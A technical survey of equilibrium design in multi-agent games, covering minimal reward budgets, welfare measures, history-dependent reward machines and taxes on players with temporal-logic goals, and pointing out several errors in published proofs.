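The repaired robots' game has this weakness, because its rewards ensure that the robots eventually stop meeting but do not enforce G ¬meet. Both robots can go through (1,1) on their first crossing and use their rewarded squares from then on. Robot A loses one unit of reward on the first delivery but still averages 1. Gutierrez and colleagues attribute the difficulty to rewards that do not depend on the history of play. If they did, the designer could withhold all rewards after the first meeting.

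## Finding the cheapest payments and guarding the players' welfare

The algorithms for weak and strong implementation only determine whether a given budget is enough. Most designers will also want to know the smallest sufficient budget and, if several schemes cost the same, which is best for the players.

### Searching for the smallest budget

Any budget larger than a sufficient one is also sufficient, so Gutierrez and colleagues use binary search. They test the budget in the middle of the range, discard the half that the result rules out, and repeat.

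In the congested network, for example, the designer wants both operators to carry traffic at the same step again and again. Levelling all the weights costs 20, so the smallest sufficient budget lies between 0 and 20. Budgets of 10, 5, 2 and 1 are enough and a budget of 0 is not, so five tests show that the minimum is 1. Searching a range up to 10³⁰ takes only about 100 tests.

The search finds the lowest cost but not a scheme that achieves it. The designer can find such a scheme by fixing its entries one at a time, testing whether some scheme of that cost has a first entry of at most a given value, then doing the same for the second entry, and so on.

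### An upper limit for the search

Binary search needs an upper limit. For weak implementation, Gutierrez and colleagues give

Σᵢ zᵢ · (|St| − 1),

where |St| is the number of states and zᵢ is the largest payoff that player i can get by deviating from the desired run.

This limit can be too low. Suppose a single player can stay in or move between two states, with weights −5 and 0. The specification requires the player to visit the first state infinitely often. The player can get 0 by staying in the second state, so the formula gives a limit of 0 · 1 = 0. But the player will keep returning to the first state only if it pays at least as much as the second, which requires a reward of 5.

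Adding the same constant to all of a player's weights changes neither the equilibria nor the rewards needed, so the designer can first shift the weights until none is negative. In this example, the weights become 0 and 5, and the formula correctly gives 5.

But shifting is not always enough. Suppose a courier returns to a hub after every visit to one of three villages. The hub and the first two villages have weight 0, and the third has weight 2. The courier can average 1 by going back and forth to the third, so the formula gives 1 · 3 = 3. If the first two villages must both recur forever, the designer must put a reward of 2 on each, 4 in total, since otherwise the courier would replace visits there with visits to the third. The formula's result is too low because it uses the courier's average payoff, which is lower than the weight of the best village.

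Levelling the weights turns every strategy profile into an equilibrium, so its cost is a safe upper limit for weak implementation. This limit is 5 in the first example and 6 in the second. The limit has few enough digits that binary search stays fast, so the error does not affect the published complexity results for weak implementation.

### When no budget is enough

Levelling gives no upper limit for strong implementation, because it does not remove bad equilibria. Suppose the player in the game with two rooms of weight 0 only has to keep returning to the left room. The published formula and the levelling cost are both 0, but the player may stay in the right room forever unless the designer adds a reward of 1 in the left room. Gutierrez and colleagues apply their limit to strong implementation without a separate proof.

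If the player must keep returning to both rooms, as in the original specification, no budget is enough. A binary search that never tests its upper limit will wrongly return that limit as the answer, and a search that keeps doubling the budget until it is enough will never stop.

A safer approach is to start by testing the largest sum the designer could pay. If that is enough, binary search can find the smallest sufficient budget below it. If not, no affordable scheme exists, though a larger budget might still work.

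### Exact budgets and unique schemes

Gutierrez and colleagues also study two yes-or-no problems. The exact-budget problem is to decide whether a given number b is the smallest sufficient budget, that is, whether b is enough and b − 1 is not. The uniqueness problem is to decide whether only one working scheme has the lowest cost. An algorithm can solve it by finding the smallest sufficient budget and then checking whether two different schemes with that cost both work.

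For example, suppose the operator of a mobile library chooses once between staying in the depot and driving one of two routes forever. The two villages are players with no choices. The payoffs per step are:

| | Operator | First village | Second village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Valley route | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Ridge route | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The specification requires the library to be on the road again and again. With a reward of 1 on either route, the operator would be just as well off staying in the depot, so strong implementation requires a reward of 2. The designer can put this reward on either route, so the cheapest scheme is not unique.

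The table lists the published complexity results. Each problem is complete for the class shown.

| Problem | LTL, weak or strong | GR(1), weak | GR(1), strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest budget | FPSPACE | FP^NP | FP^Σ₂ᴾ |
| Is b the smallest budget? | PSPACE | Dᴾ | D₂ᴾ |
| Is the cheapest scheme unique? | PSPACE | Δ₂ᴾ | Δ₃ᴾ |

An F at the start of a name means the algorithm computes a value instead of answering yes or no. FP^NP and Δ₂ᴾ allow polynomial time with an oracle for NP problems. Dᴾ contains problems that combine one NP condition, such as "b is enough", with the negation of another, such as "b − 1 is not enough". The classes in the last column are defined the same way, with Σ₂ᴾ in place of NP.

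For strong implementation, the algorithms for the first and third problems still lack a valid upper limit on the search. The second problem needs no such limit because b is part of the input. The hardness proof for finding the smallest budget with a GR(1) specification also relies on the two-player game that fails for strong implementation.

### The travelling-salesman proof

Gutierrez and colleagues prove that finding the smallest budget is hard for weak implementation with GR(1) using the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In their game, a single player travels along the roads, and the state records the current city and the last road taken. Taking a road of length c gives the player a reward of C − c, where C is the length of the longest road. The player can also retire at any time and receive C per step forever. The specification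 requires the player to visit every city infinitely often.

The player loses c by taking a road of length c instead of retiring. Rewards equal to the lengths of the roads on a round trip offset these losses, so a budget equal to the length of the shortest round trip is enough. Gutierrez and colleagues argue that no smaller budget would work.

However, it can be, because the cost counts each reward once, while the player collects it on every visit. Suppose roads of length 1 connect each of the cities P and Q to each of the cities 1, 2 and 3. The shortest round trip through all five cities uses six roads. The player earns 0 on every road and 1 in retirement. The designer pays 2 for arriving in city 3 from Q and 2 for arriving in P from city 3, so the scheme costs only 4. The player can then repeat the route P, 1, Q, 3, P, 2, Q, 3, collecting each reward twice in eight steps. This route averages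 1 per step, and no other route averages more.

The hardness result itself is correct, and a simpler game proves it. Take a logical formula with n variables. A single player moves freely among a resting state with weight 0 and one state for each variable and each negated variable, and may stay in any of them. The specification requires two kinds of condition to recur:

- For each variable, the player visits its state or the state of its negation.
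- For each clause, the player visits the state of at least one variable or negated variable in it.

The player keeps returning to a state only if the reward there raises the state's weight to at least 0, so the designer must find the cheapest set of states to reward that meets all the conditions. With K = 2ⁿ⁺¹, the state for each negated variable has weight −K, and the state for the i-th variable without negation has weight −K − 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ. If the formula is satisfiable, the cheapest set contains exactly one state for each variable and represents the first satisfying assignment in alphabetical order, with "false" before "true". Finding this assignment is a standard FP^NP-complete problem. Variants of the game show that the exact-budget and uniqueness problems for weak implementation are also hard.

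### Two measures of welfare

A scheme can satisfy the specification at the lowest cost and still leave some players badly off. Gutierrez and colleagues left this problem for future work in 2019 and took it up in the 2024 version, with two measures of welfare. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs, and egalitarian welfare is the lowest payoff of any player:

usw(σ) = Σᵢ payᵢ(σ), esw(σ) = minᵢ payᵢ(σ).

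Utilitarian welfare, the sum of the players' payoffs, and egalitarian welfare, the lowest payoff, both include the rewards. In the library example, a reward of 2 on the valley route gives the three players payoffs of 2, 6 and 0. The same reward on the ridge route gives them 2 each. The valley route has the higher utilitarian welfare, 8 against 6, but the ridge route has the higher egalitarian welfare, 2 against 0. A designer who requires a total of at least 7 must choose the valley, and one who requires at least 1 for every player must choose the ridge.

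Gutierrez and colleagues point out that a designer who maximises the sum might spend the whole budget on one player. They support the egalitarian measure with John Rawls's idea of choosing rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's own position, and they also give a practical reason. Suppose each move uses 2 units of robot B's energy instead of 1. In equilibrium robot A still averages 1/2, but robot B averages −1/2 and will eventually run out of energy. The sum is 0, so a designer who looks only at utilitarian welfare could miss the problem. The rewards that stop the robots meeting also raise robot B's average to 0. Even then, a robot with too little energy at the start could run out during a period of losses.

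### Adding a dummy player

To check whether utilitarian welfare is at least t, Gutierrez and colleagues add a dummy player whose actions have no effect and whose weight in every state is the sum of the other players' weights. On a run that ends in a repeating cycle, the dummy's mean payoff is therefore the sum of the other players' mean payoffs. The algorithm can then require the dummy's mean payoff to be at least t, just as it requires each player's to meet a threshold. For a GR(1) specification, this adds one constraint to each linear program. Egalitarian welfare needs no dummy, because the algorithm can require each player i to receive at least the larger of zᵢ and t.

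The published construction sets the dummy's weights before adding the rewards, although welfare is defined to include the rewards. On the valley route, this would give the dummy 6 instead of 8, which is below a threshold of 7. A program should therefore calculate the dummy's weights after guessing the scheme. It must also prevent the designer from paying the dummy, because that would raise the measured welfare without helping any real player.

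### The worst equilibrium or one good run

By definition, a scheme passes only if every equilibrium, including those that violate the specification, has welfare of at least t. But the proof for weak implementation only requires that some equilibrium run satisfies the specification and has welfare of at least t.

In the library example, suppose the budget is 1 and the total welfare must be at least 5. If the designer adds a reward of 1 on the valley route, driving there is an equilibrium with total welfare 7, so the scheme passes the test in the proof. But staying in the depot is also an equilibrium, with total welfare 1, so the scheme does not meet the definition. A reward on the ridge route fails for the same reason.

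For strong implementation, the proof checks that some equilibrium has enough welfare and that every such equilibrium satisfies the specification. An equilibrium with too little welfare can violate the specification without failing this check. The same reward of 1 on the valley route therefore passes, even though the operator might stay in the depot and violate the specification.

A test that follows the definition must verify that every equilibrium has welfare of at least t, in addition to the usual checks for weak or strong implementation.

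With these corrections, the welfare problems remain PSPACE-complete for LTL, and strong implementation with GR(1) remains Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Only the result for weak implementation with GR(1) changes, which Gutierrez and colleagues state is NP-complete for both measures. With a budget of 0 and a specification that is always true, this problem includes deciding whether every equilibrium has enough welfare. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, proved that deciding whether every equilibrium gives a particular player more than a threshold is coNP-complete. Adding a player who has no choices, and whose weights cancel out those of everybody except that particular player, makes the sum of all payoffs equal to that player's payoff. The welfare problem can therefore be in NP only if NP equals coNP.

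Weak implementation with a welfare threshold is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for GR(1). The hardness proof takes the three-voter game from strong implementation and adds a player who has no choices and loses heavily at every step until the game stops. Every equilibrium then meets the welfare threshold exactly when the game stops in every equilibrium.

The proof does show that it is NP-complete to find a scheme under which at least one equilibrium both satisfies the specification and has enough welfare. Such a scheme suits a designer who can tell the players which equilibrium to play. A designer who cannot needs a guarantee for the worst equilibrium, which *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design* treats as a separate problem. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, by Gutierrez and colleagues, had already studied welfare requirements of this kind for games without added rewards.

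## Payments that depend on the history of play

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2024) use reward schemes that depend only on the current state, and no such scheme can make the player in the two-room game keep returning to both rooms. In *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design*, Najib and Perelli add memory to the scheme, so that it can pay the player for changing rooms.

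### What a reward machine does

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that the designer runs alongside the game. At each step, it reads the game's current state s and pays each player i a whole number τᵢ(s, q) ≥ 0, which may also depend on the machine's own memory state q. It then moves to a new memory state. The player's weight for that step is

wᵢ(s) + τᵢ(s, q).

The total payment to all players in any one step cannot exceed the budget β. A state-based scheme is a reward machine with one memory state.

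For the two rooms, a machine with two memory states is enough. It stores the previous room and pays 1 whenever the current room is different. The player can average 1 only by changing rooms at every step from some point on, so every equilibrium run visits both rooms infinitely often. If the machine pays only for every hundredth change, the player still does best by changing rooms at every step, and the designer's average payout falls from 1 to 1/100.

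The game and the machine together form a larger game, whose states are pairs of a game state and a memory state. In this example, the states are the four pairs of current and previous room, and two of them carry a reward. Any reward machine is therefore a state-based scheme on a larger arena, so once the designer has chosen a machine, they can check it with the same procedures for E-Nash and A-Nash.

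Memory does not help if the arena merges outcomes that need different payments, because the machine reads only states. In the version of the firms' game where one state covers every outcome with an old standard, the machine cannot distinguish a firm that switched alone from one that did not.

### Never meeting at all

A reward machine can also enforce some specifications that forbid even one mistake. If the player must never enter the right room, the machine can pay 1 per step until the first visit to that room and nothing afterwards. A single visit then reduces the player's average from 1 to 0.

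With several players, the designer has to be careful about whose mistakes cancel whose payments. In the repaired robots' game, robot A earns an extra unit for a delivery through (1,0) and robot B for one through (1,1). Suppose the designer stops both payments after the first meeting. The robots can then be in equilibrium even if they meet in (1,1) on every crossing and average 1/2 each. Robot A could avoid the first meeting, but robot B can threaten to block it from then on:

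- If robot B is outside (1,0) and robot A is too, robot B moves into (1,0).
- If robot B is in (1,0), it moves to (1,1), from which it can reach every other square.
- If robot A is in (1,0), robot B moves into the corner where robot A has to deliver.

Robot A must either keep turning away or meet robot B, so it never earns an extra unit and still averages at most 1/2. Robot A can threaten robot B in the same way. The scheme therefore brings back the bad equilibria that the simpler payments had removed.

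The designer can avoid this by making each robot's payment depend only on that robot's own history. Robot A's lane consists of (0,0), (1,0) and (2,1), and robot B's of (2,0), (1,1) and (0,1). Each robot earns an extra unit per delivery as long as it has never left its lane. A robot that stays in its lane can average 1 whatever the other does, but a robot that ever leaves averages at most 1/2. Both robots therefore stay in their lanes in every equilibrium, and they never meet because the lanes share no squares. The machine only has to track which robots have left their lanes.

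### A designer with a payoff of its own

Najib and Perelli replace the temporal-logic specification with a payoff for the designer. Each state has a global weight w_g(s), and the designer receives the mean payoff of the global weights minus the payments. A game's best equilibrium value is the highest payoff to the designer that its equilibria achieve or approach, and its worst equilibrium value is the lowest.

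The weak improvement problem is to decide whether some reward machine raises the best equilibrium value by more than a given amount Δ. The strong improvement problem is the same for the worst equilibrium value, which is relevant when the designer cannot tell the players which equilibrium to play.

In their example, a robot moves between a starting point t, a left corridor l, a right corridor r and a destination m. From t it can enter either corridor, and from a corridor it can go on to m or back to t. From m it can only return to t. The robot earns nothing anywhere, so every run is an equilibrium run. The designer earns 2 in m and 1 in l, and the budget is 1 per step.

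| Payments to the robot | What the robot does in the worst equilibrium | Designer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Goes back and forth between t and r | 0 |
| 1 in m | Delivers through r | 1/3 |
| 1 in l and 1 in m | Delivers through l | 1/3 |
| 1 for each arrival in m from l | Delivers through l | 2/3 |
| 1 for every second arrival in m from l | Delivers through l | 5/6 |
| 1 for every k-th arrival in m from l | Delivers through l | 1 − 1/(3k) |

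A delivery through l takes three steps and earns the designer 3, so paying one unit every k deliveries leaves (3k − 1)/(3k) per step. This approaches 1 as k grows, but no machine achieves 1. If the robot can earn a positive average, it does so in every equilibrium, and the designer pays for it from an income of at most 1 per step, which leaves less than 1. If the robot can't earn a positive average, it has no reason to prefer one run over another, and going back and forth between t and r is still an equilibrium.

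Najib and Perelli use the example to show that reward machines can do more than state-based schemes. No state-based scheme gives the designer more than 1/3 here, but only because payments have to be whole numbers. If the designer could pay a hundredth of a unit in l and another in m, the robot would always deliver through l and the designer would receive 1 − 1/150. The reward machine uses its memory here to spread one unit over many deliveries. In the game with two rooms, however, no state-based scheme works even with fractional payments.

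Even before the designer pays anything, there can be a worst value that no equilibrium attains. In another of Najib and Perelli's games, two players go round a circuit, and each waits k steps at one of the stops. The designer's payoff is −k/(2k + 2), which falls towards −1/2 as k grows. Any k can occur in an equilibrium, because each player can threaten to stop waiting if the other does. A program that searches for the exact value by repeatedly halving a range might therefore never finish, so Najib and Perelli compute values only to within a chosen ε > 0. The answer to an improvement problem is then reliable unless the true improvement is within ε of Δ.

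### Turning the designer into a player

Najib and Perelli search over all reward machines at once by adding a player, here called the paymaster, to the game. The paymaster's actions are the lists of payments that total at most β. The new game's states also record the latest payments, which count towards the players' weights. The paymaster's weight is the global weight minus the payments.

A strategy for the paymaster is a finite-state machine that reads states and outputs payments, so it is a reward machine in different notation. Payments arrive one step late in the new game, which does not affect long-run averages. Once the paymaster's strategy is fixed, the other players' strategies form an equilibrium exactly when they do under the corresponding reward machine. The designer is now a leader, as in rational synthesis, but one who can only pay the followers and cannot make moves.

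The new game is manageable in size only if the budget is small and fixed. With ten players and a budget of 10, the paymaster has 184,756 possible actions at every step.

A binary search between the designer's lowest and highest weights approximates the worst equilibrium value of a game. Each step tests whether some equilibrium gives the designer a payoff in the lower half of the remaining range. For the machine that pays for each arrival from l, the range is 0 to 2. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the search tests the midpoints 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875 and returns 0.6875, slightly above the true value of 2/3. Each test is the problem that Ummels and Wojtczak showed to be in NP, with one more linear constraint for the designer's payoff. The search for the best value checks the upper half first.

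To decide weak improvement, the algorithm then compares the best equilibrium value of the game with the paymaster to that of the original game. This is enough because the first value is the best that any machine can achieve in its best equilibrium. The algorithm runs in polynomial time with an NP oracle.

Gupta, Deepak and colleagues (2015), in *Incentive Stackelberg Mean-payoff Games*, had already studied history-dependent payments by a leader who also moves in the game and suggests strategies to the followers. In one of their examples, a shared cycle gives the leader 1 per step and each of four followers 1/4, but a follower could get 1/3 by leaving. The leader pays each follower the 1/12 difference and keeps 2/3, twice what it could get without payments. The leader can also make the threat of punishment credible by promising to pay the other followers for punishing a deviator, and it pays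 nothing for this unless someone deviates.

Gupta and colleagues prove that the leader can always achieve its best payoff, because indifferent followers do as the leader suggests. Deciding whether the leader can reach a given payoff is NP-complete.

### A gap in the hardness proof

Najib and Perelli state that computing the best or worst value to within ε is FP^NP-complete. They prove hardness using the travelling-salesman problem. Each of n cities is a player who earns n whenever the traveller visits it, and any city can end the journey, after which everybody earns 1 per step. In an equilibrium where the journey never ends, the traveller must therefore visit every city on exactly 1/n of the steps. They conclude that the traveller repeats a round trip through all the cities.

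However, other routes visit the cities equally often. Suppose two groups of three cities have roads of length 1 within each group and 10 between the groups. The shortest round trip has length 24. The traveller can also circle the first group k times, cross over, circle the second group k times and return. The total length of six steps is then 6 + 18/k on average, which approaches 6 as k grows, so the worst value is 6 instead of 24. The hardness proofs for weak and strong improvement make the same assumption.

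Computing the worst value is at least NP-hard. The proof uses a different game. Three voters choose by majority between a safe state, which gives the designer 1 per step, and the game from the hardness proof for weak implementation, which gives the designer 0. That game has an equilibrium exactly when a logical formula is satisfiable, so the worst value is 0 if the formula is satisfiable and 1 otherwise.

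### Removing an equilibrium by making it unstable

The hardness proof for strong improvement also contains a trick that a designer could use in practice. Suppose a driver chooses once between a delivery round and the depot and earns 1 per step either way. The designer earns 2 per step from the round and nothing from the depot. At the depot, two clerks each show one side of a coin, and the game then stays forever in one of two states, depending on whether the coins match. The clerks earn nothing, so going to the depot is an equilibrium, and the designer's worst equilibrium value is 0.

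Now the designer promises the first clerk 1 per step if the coins match and the second clerk 1 per step if they differ. On any run through the depot, one of them therefore has a reason to change its coin. The delivery round is the only remaining equilibrium run. The designer pays nothing on it, and the worst value rises from 0 to 2.

By the definition, this is a strong improvement of 2. But the driver has no more reason to choose the round, and if the driver goes to the depot anyway, the designer now loses 1 per step. The result also requires that the clerks cannot randomise. If they can each toss a fair coin, neither can gain by changing strategy, so going to the depot is an equilibrium again, and the designer's payoff is −1 instead of 0. A designer who cannot rule out coin tosses should not count this as a success.

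Paying the driver is safer. If the designer pays 1 at every tenth step of the round, the driver clearly prefers the round, and the designer still receives 1.9 per step.

The trick needs no memory, so it can also make a state-based scheme pass the test for strong implementation. Under both definitions, a designer gains nothing by destroying every equilibrium, since strong implementation requires one to exist and Najib and Perelli set the value of a game without equilibria to the designer's lowest weight. However, their binary search for the worst value returns the highest weight for such a game, because every test fails, so a program should first check that an equilibrium exists.

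### The wrong worst case

For strong improvement, the designer chooses the machine and should only have to fear the players' choice of equilibrium. The value to compute is therefore

sup over machines M of inf over equilibria σ under M of the designer's payoff.

The printed procedure instead computes the worst equilibrium value of the game with the paymaster. Since each equilibrium of that game includes a strategy for the paymaster, the procedure takes the worst case over the machines too:

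inf over machines M of inf over equilibria σ under M of the designer's payoff.

One of these machines pays nothing, so its equilibria are those of the original game. If the original game has an equilibrium, the computed value therefore cannot exceed the original worst value, and the procedure returns "no" for every Δ ≥ 0, apart from rounding errors smaller than ε.

This contradicts the delivery example, where a machine raises the worst value from 0 to 2/3. The game with the paymaster also includes a machine that pays the robot 1 at every step, whatever the robot does. The robot then has no incentive to stop going back and forth between t and r, which gives the designer −1. The procedure compares −1 with 0 and reports that no improvement is possible. A designer who used the published method to extract a machine from the equilibrium with the worst value would get this wasteful one.

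The version in the ECAI 2024 proceedings contains the same procedure, and no correction seems to have appeared. The equivalence between reward machines and the paymaster's strategies and the method for weak improvement are still valid. But the claim that strong improvement takes polynomial time with an NP oracle now lacks a proof.

### What can replace the procedure

With a single player, the problem is easy to solve. Let p be the highest average that the player can get without payments. Suppose the designer wants the player to repeat a cycle that gives the player w and the designer g per step, before payments. The machine pays the player along the route to this cycle and around it, and stops forever once the player leaves. If the player's average with payments is slightly above p, following the route is its only best choice. The designer's payoff can therefore come as close as it likes to

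g − max(0, p − w),

provided that p − w is smaller than the budget. No machine can do better with this cycle, because payments never reduce what the player can get elsewhere. In the delivery example, p and w are 0 and g is 1, which gives the limit of 1. The designer is in the same position as the leader in the work of Filiot and colleagues, who can approach the adversarial value but may not be able to achieve it.

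With several players, this method makes the desired run an equilibrium, but other equilibria may remain in which two or more players deviate from that run together and none of them can gain by returning alone. The designer then faces a form of non-cooperative rational synthesis, and Brice lists the general problem for several followers with mean payoffs as open. Strong improvement might be decidable even if the general problem is not, because the designer can only make payments.

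A designer can meanwhile try reward machines in order of size, as with a leader's strategies, checking for each one that an equilibrium exists and computing the worst value. Here too, the search never stops if no machine is good enough.

*Incentive Design for Rational Agents* (Hyland, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that always stops for a different kind of goal. The players and the designer have goals in LTL[F], a version of LTL whose formulas take values between −1 and 1 instead of being only true or false. Dynamic incentive schemes can change the values of certain variables after each history, choosing from a finite set of options. The paper shows that these schemes can achieve more than static ones, which depend only on the current state. Checking a given scheme is 2EXPTIME-complete for both kinds. Finding one that guarantees the designer a given value is also 2EXPTIME-complete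 for static schemes, and takes at most triple-exponential time for dynamic ones. An LTL[F] formula can take only finitely many values in a given game, so, unlike in the delivery example, the designer's payoff cannot keep approaching a limit without reaching it.

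## Taxes on players who have temporal-logic goals

Reward schemes assume that players care only about their average payoff, so a designer with enough money can outbid any other incentive. But some components have goals that money can't override, such as a robot programmed never to crash, whatever the cost. Suppose each player first wants an LTL goal to hold and only then wants low costs. Under these lexicographic preferences, money can change which of two runs a player prefers only if both achieve its goal or both miss it.

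### Incentives in a single round

*Incentive engineering for Boolean games* (Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues, 2013) introduced weak and strong implementation for players of this kind. A Boolean game lasts one round. Each player controls some true-or-false variables and has a goal, a logical formula that may also depend on other players' variables. Setting a variable to true or false can have a cost. The designer has its own formula and may tax each of these choices.

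In the paper's opening example, player 1 wants q to be true, and player 2 wants q or r to be true. Player 2 controls both variables. Setting q to true costs 10 and everything else is free, so player 2 sets only r to true, and player 1 misses its goal. If the designer puts a tax of 11 on setting r to true, player 2's cheapest way to achieve its goal is to set only q to true, which also achieves player 1's goal. Player 2 pays no tax but is 10 worse off than before.

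No tax can make player 2 set both variables to false, because player 2 would then miss its goal. The designer therefore has to know the players' goals. If player 2's goal were actually for r to be true, it would pay the tax of 11 and player 1 would still miss its goal.

Wooldridge and colleagues prove that weak implementation is possible exactly when some outcome satisfies the designer's formula and no player who misses its goal there could achieve it by changing only its own choice. If such an outcome exists, the designer can use taxes to make all choices equally expensive, then add a small tax ε to every choice that differs from the desired one. No single tax needs to exceed the highest total cost any player can incur, plus ε. If no such outcome exists, then in every outcome that satisfies the designer's formula, some player who misses its goal can achieve it by switching, and taxes cannot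 prevent this.

Matching pennies is an example of the second case if each player's goal is to win. Whatever the taxes, the loser will switch to the other side of its coin, so the game has no equilibrium. When winning was only worth a payoff of 1, a reward of 1 was enough to give the game an equilibrium.

Strong implementation can fail even when all the players can achieve their goals. Suppose one player controls p, another controls q, and both want the two variables to be equal. The designer wants both variables to be true. If both are false, neither player can change its variable alone without failing to achieve its goal, so this unwanted equilibrium remains under every tax.

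### A correction to the complexity of strong implementation

Weak implementation in Boolean games is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Wooldridge and colleagues claimed the same of strong implementation, but Hyland (2026), in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, found an error in the proof, which the original authors confirmed. An algorithm for strong implementation must guess the taxes, then check every outcome, and for each outcome that violates the specification, find a player with a profitable deviation. This last step puts the problem in Σ₃ᴾ, one level higher.

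Hyland proves that strong implementation is Σ₃ᴾ-complete for a designer who may observe only some of the variables. It is just as hard for a designer who observes everything. Take a formula F over three groups of variables, x, y and z, and ask whether some x-values are such that, for all y-values, some z-values make F true. This is a standard Σ₃ᴾ-complete problem, and a game with four players encodes it:

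- One player has no goal and sets the x-variables, so the designer can select their values with taxes.
- Two players each set their own copy of the y-variables, and both want the copies to agree. Neither can change its copy alone without losing its goal, so taxes can't rule out any y-values.
- The last player sets the z-variables and wants F to be true.

The designer also wants F to be true. In every equilibrium the copies agree, and the last player makes F true if it can. Strong implementation therefore succeeds exactly when the answer to the original question is yes.

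### Costs and taxes in concurrent games

Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2023), in *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games*, extended the model to infinite play. Each player i has an LTL goal γᵢ and a cost Cᵢ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s and joint action a. Write Cᵢ(π) for its average cost per step on a run π. The player's utility is

uᵢ(π) = 1 + cᵢ* − Cᵢ(π) if π satisfies γᵢ, and uᵢ(π) = −Cᵢ(π) otherwise,

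where cᵢ* is the highest cost that player i can incur in one step. A run that achieves the goal is therefore worth at least 1, and any other run is worth at most 0. The value of cᵢ* has to include the taxes, as Hyland specifies in the later version. Otherwise a large enough tax could push the utility of achieving the goal below 0, and the player would give it up.

A static tax scheme adds an amount τᵢ(s, a) ≥ 0 to player i's cost whenever the players choose the joint action a in state s. A dynamic tax scheme is a finite-state machine that reads the joint actions and outputs a static scheme at each step, so it can charge different amounts for the same joint action in the same state at different times. It resembles the reward machines of Najib and Perelli, but those machines read only states.

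A tax based on players' actions can work where rewards attached to states fail. In the firms' game where one state covers every outcome with an old standard, no reward attached to states could stop both firms from keeping the old standard. A dynamic tax can depend on the firms' past choices, so it can charge the first firm 2 per step forever if both keep the old standard. The first firm would then rather switch alone, even though this leaves it 1 per step worse off than joint adoption. Once one firm has adopted the new standard, the other gains by following.

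### Creating equilibria with taxes

Let G⁰ be the game without costs, in which players care only about their goals. Every equilibrium under taxes is also an equilibrium of G⁰, because a player who could achieve a missed goal by deviating would do so whatever the cost. Conversely, the designer can restore every equilibrium of G⁰ by using taxes to equalize the costs, just as rewards can equalize the weights.

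Taxes can therefore create an equilibrium only if high costs had prevented it. A designer can solve weak implementation by removing the costs and running the E-Nash algorithm from *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* on the ordinary game with LTL goals that remains. Hyland and colleagues conclude that weak implementation is 2EXPTIME-complete, and that dynamic taxes can't achieve it in any game where static taxes fail.

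For example, suppose a courier returns to a hub after every visit to one of two villages. Its goal is to keep visiting both, and the trips are free. If the designer wants the visits to the second village to stop eventually, no tax can achieve this. With a tax of 1,000 on each trip there, the courier will go less often but never stop. A round trip takes two steps, so going on every thousandth trip costs 0.5 per step on average, and going on every ten-thousandth costs 0.05. Since a longer cycle always lowers the average tax, the courier has no best finite-state strategy, and the taxed game has no equilibrium.

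### Where a static tax fails

Hyland and colleagues use a four-state game to prove that dynamic taxes are more powerful for strong implementation. In the game, two robots meet at a junction every second step, and each takes the left or the right lane. They pass cleanly if they choose different lanes, scrape past each other if both go left, and have to turn back if both go right. Each robot's goal is to get through again and again. A robot pays 2 at a junction whenever the other robot takes the right lane.

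| | B goes left | B goes right |
|---|---|---|
| A goes left | Scrape past; costs 0, 0 | Pass cleanly; costs 2, 0 |
| A goes right | Pass cleanly; costs 0, 2 | Turn back; costs 2, 2 |

The designer wants the robots never to choose the same lane. Without taxes, both going left forever is an equilibrium, since both robots achieve their goals at no cost.

A static tax can discourage the robots from scraping past each other forever, but it can't prevent a single scrape. Suppose the robots always pass cleanly in some equilibrium under a static tax. If both instead go left at the first junction, then follow their equilibrium strategies from the second junction on, whatever happened at the first, the result is still an equilibrium because neither their goals nor their average costs depend on the first junction. This new equilibrium violates the specification.

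A dynamic tax of 3 solves the problem. The designer charges nothing until the robots first choose the same lane, and then charges each robot 3 per step forever. Either robot can avoid this by itself, because it can predict what the other's machine will do and always take the opposite lane. That achieves its goal and costs at most 2 every second step, an average of at most 1. Choosing the same lane even once leads to an average cost of at least 3, so it can't happen in an equilibrium. An equilibrium exists in which robot A always goes left and robot B always goes right, so neither pays any tax. Robot A's average cost is 1, and changing lanes would raise it to at least 3.

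In the delivery game, a similar joint penalty brought back the bad equilibria because one robot could block the other's only way of avoiding it. The joint penalty at this junction works because each robot can always avoid it by choosing the free lane.

### Which equilibria taxes can remove

Hyland shows that a static tax can remove an equilibrium of G⁰ if and only if some player can change how often the run's repeating cycle uses certain pairs of state and joint action without changing whether its goal holds. The designer then taxes a pair that occurs more often on the unwanted run than on the changed run. (The sign is reversed in the printed proof, so the designer there taxes the pairs that occur less often.) Hyland also shows that a dynamic tax can remove an equilibrium if and only if some player can change the run at all without changing whether its goal holds.

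Suppose the designer now wants the courier to alternate between the villages from some point on. Static taxes cannot ensure this. Repeatedly visiting the first village twice and then the second twice uses each trip as often as strict alternation does, so a static tax costs the same on both patterns. If the total taxes on the two round trips are equal, both patterns are equilibria. If one round trip costs more, the courier makes it less and less often, and no equilibrium remains. A dynamic tax of 1 on visiting the same village twice in a row does ensure alternation, because only a courier who eventually always alternates pays an average of 0.

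Dynamic taxes can remove any equilibrium except those in which every player achieves its goal and would lose it by behaving differently in any way. For example, suppose two drivers choose a side of the road at every step and both want to always be on the same side. The designer wants both on the left. If both always drive on the right, they are in an equilibrium that no tax can remove, because a driver who changes sides even once can no longer achieve its goal.

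Removing several equilibria together is harder, because the taxes that remove one may preserve another. Hyland and colleagues represent the problem as a graph whose nodes are strategy profiles. Each edge is a change of strategy by one player that changes the run without losing that player a goal it had achieved. To remove the bad equilibria, the designer chooses an outgoing edge for each one and sets taxes that make the change profitable. A finite set of equilibria is removable if the designer can choose these edges without creating a cycle in which the same player makes every change. On such a cycle, each run would have to cost that player less than the one before, so the starting run would have to cost less than itself. Cycles that involve two or more players cause no difficulty, since one player may prefer a change that another wants to undo.

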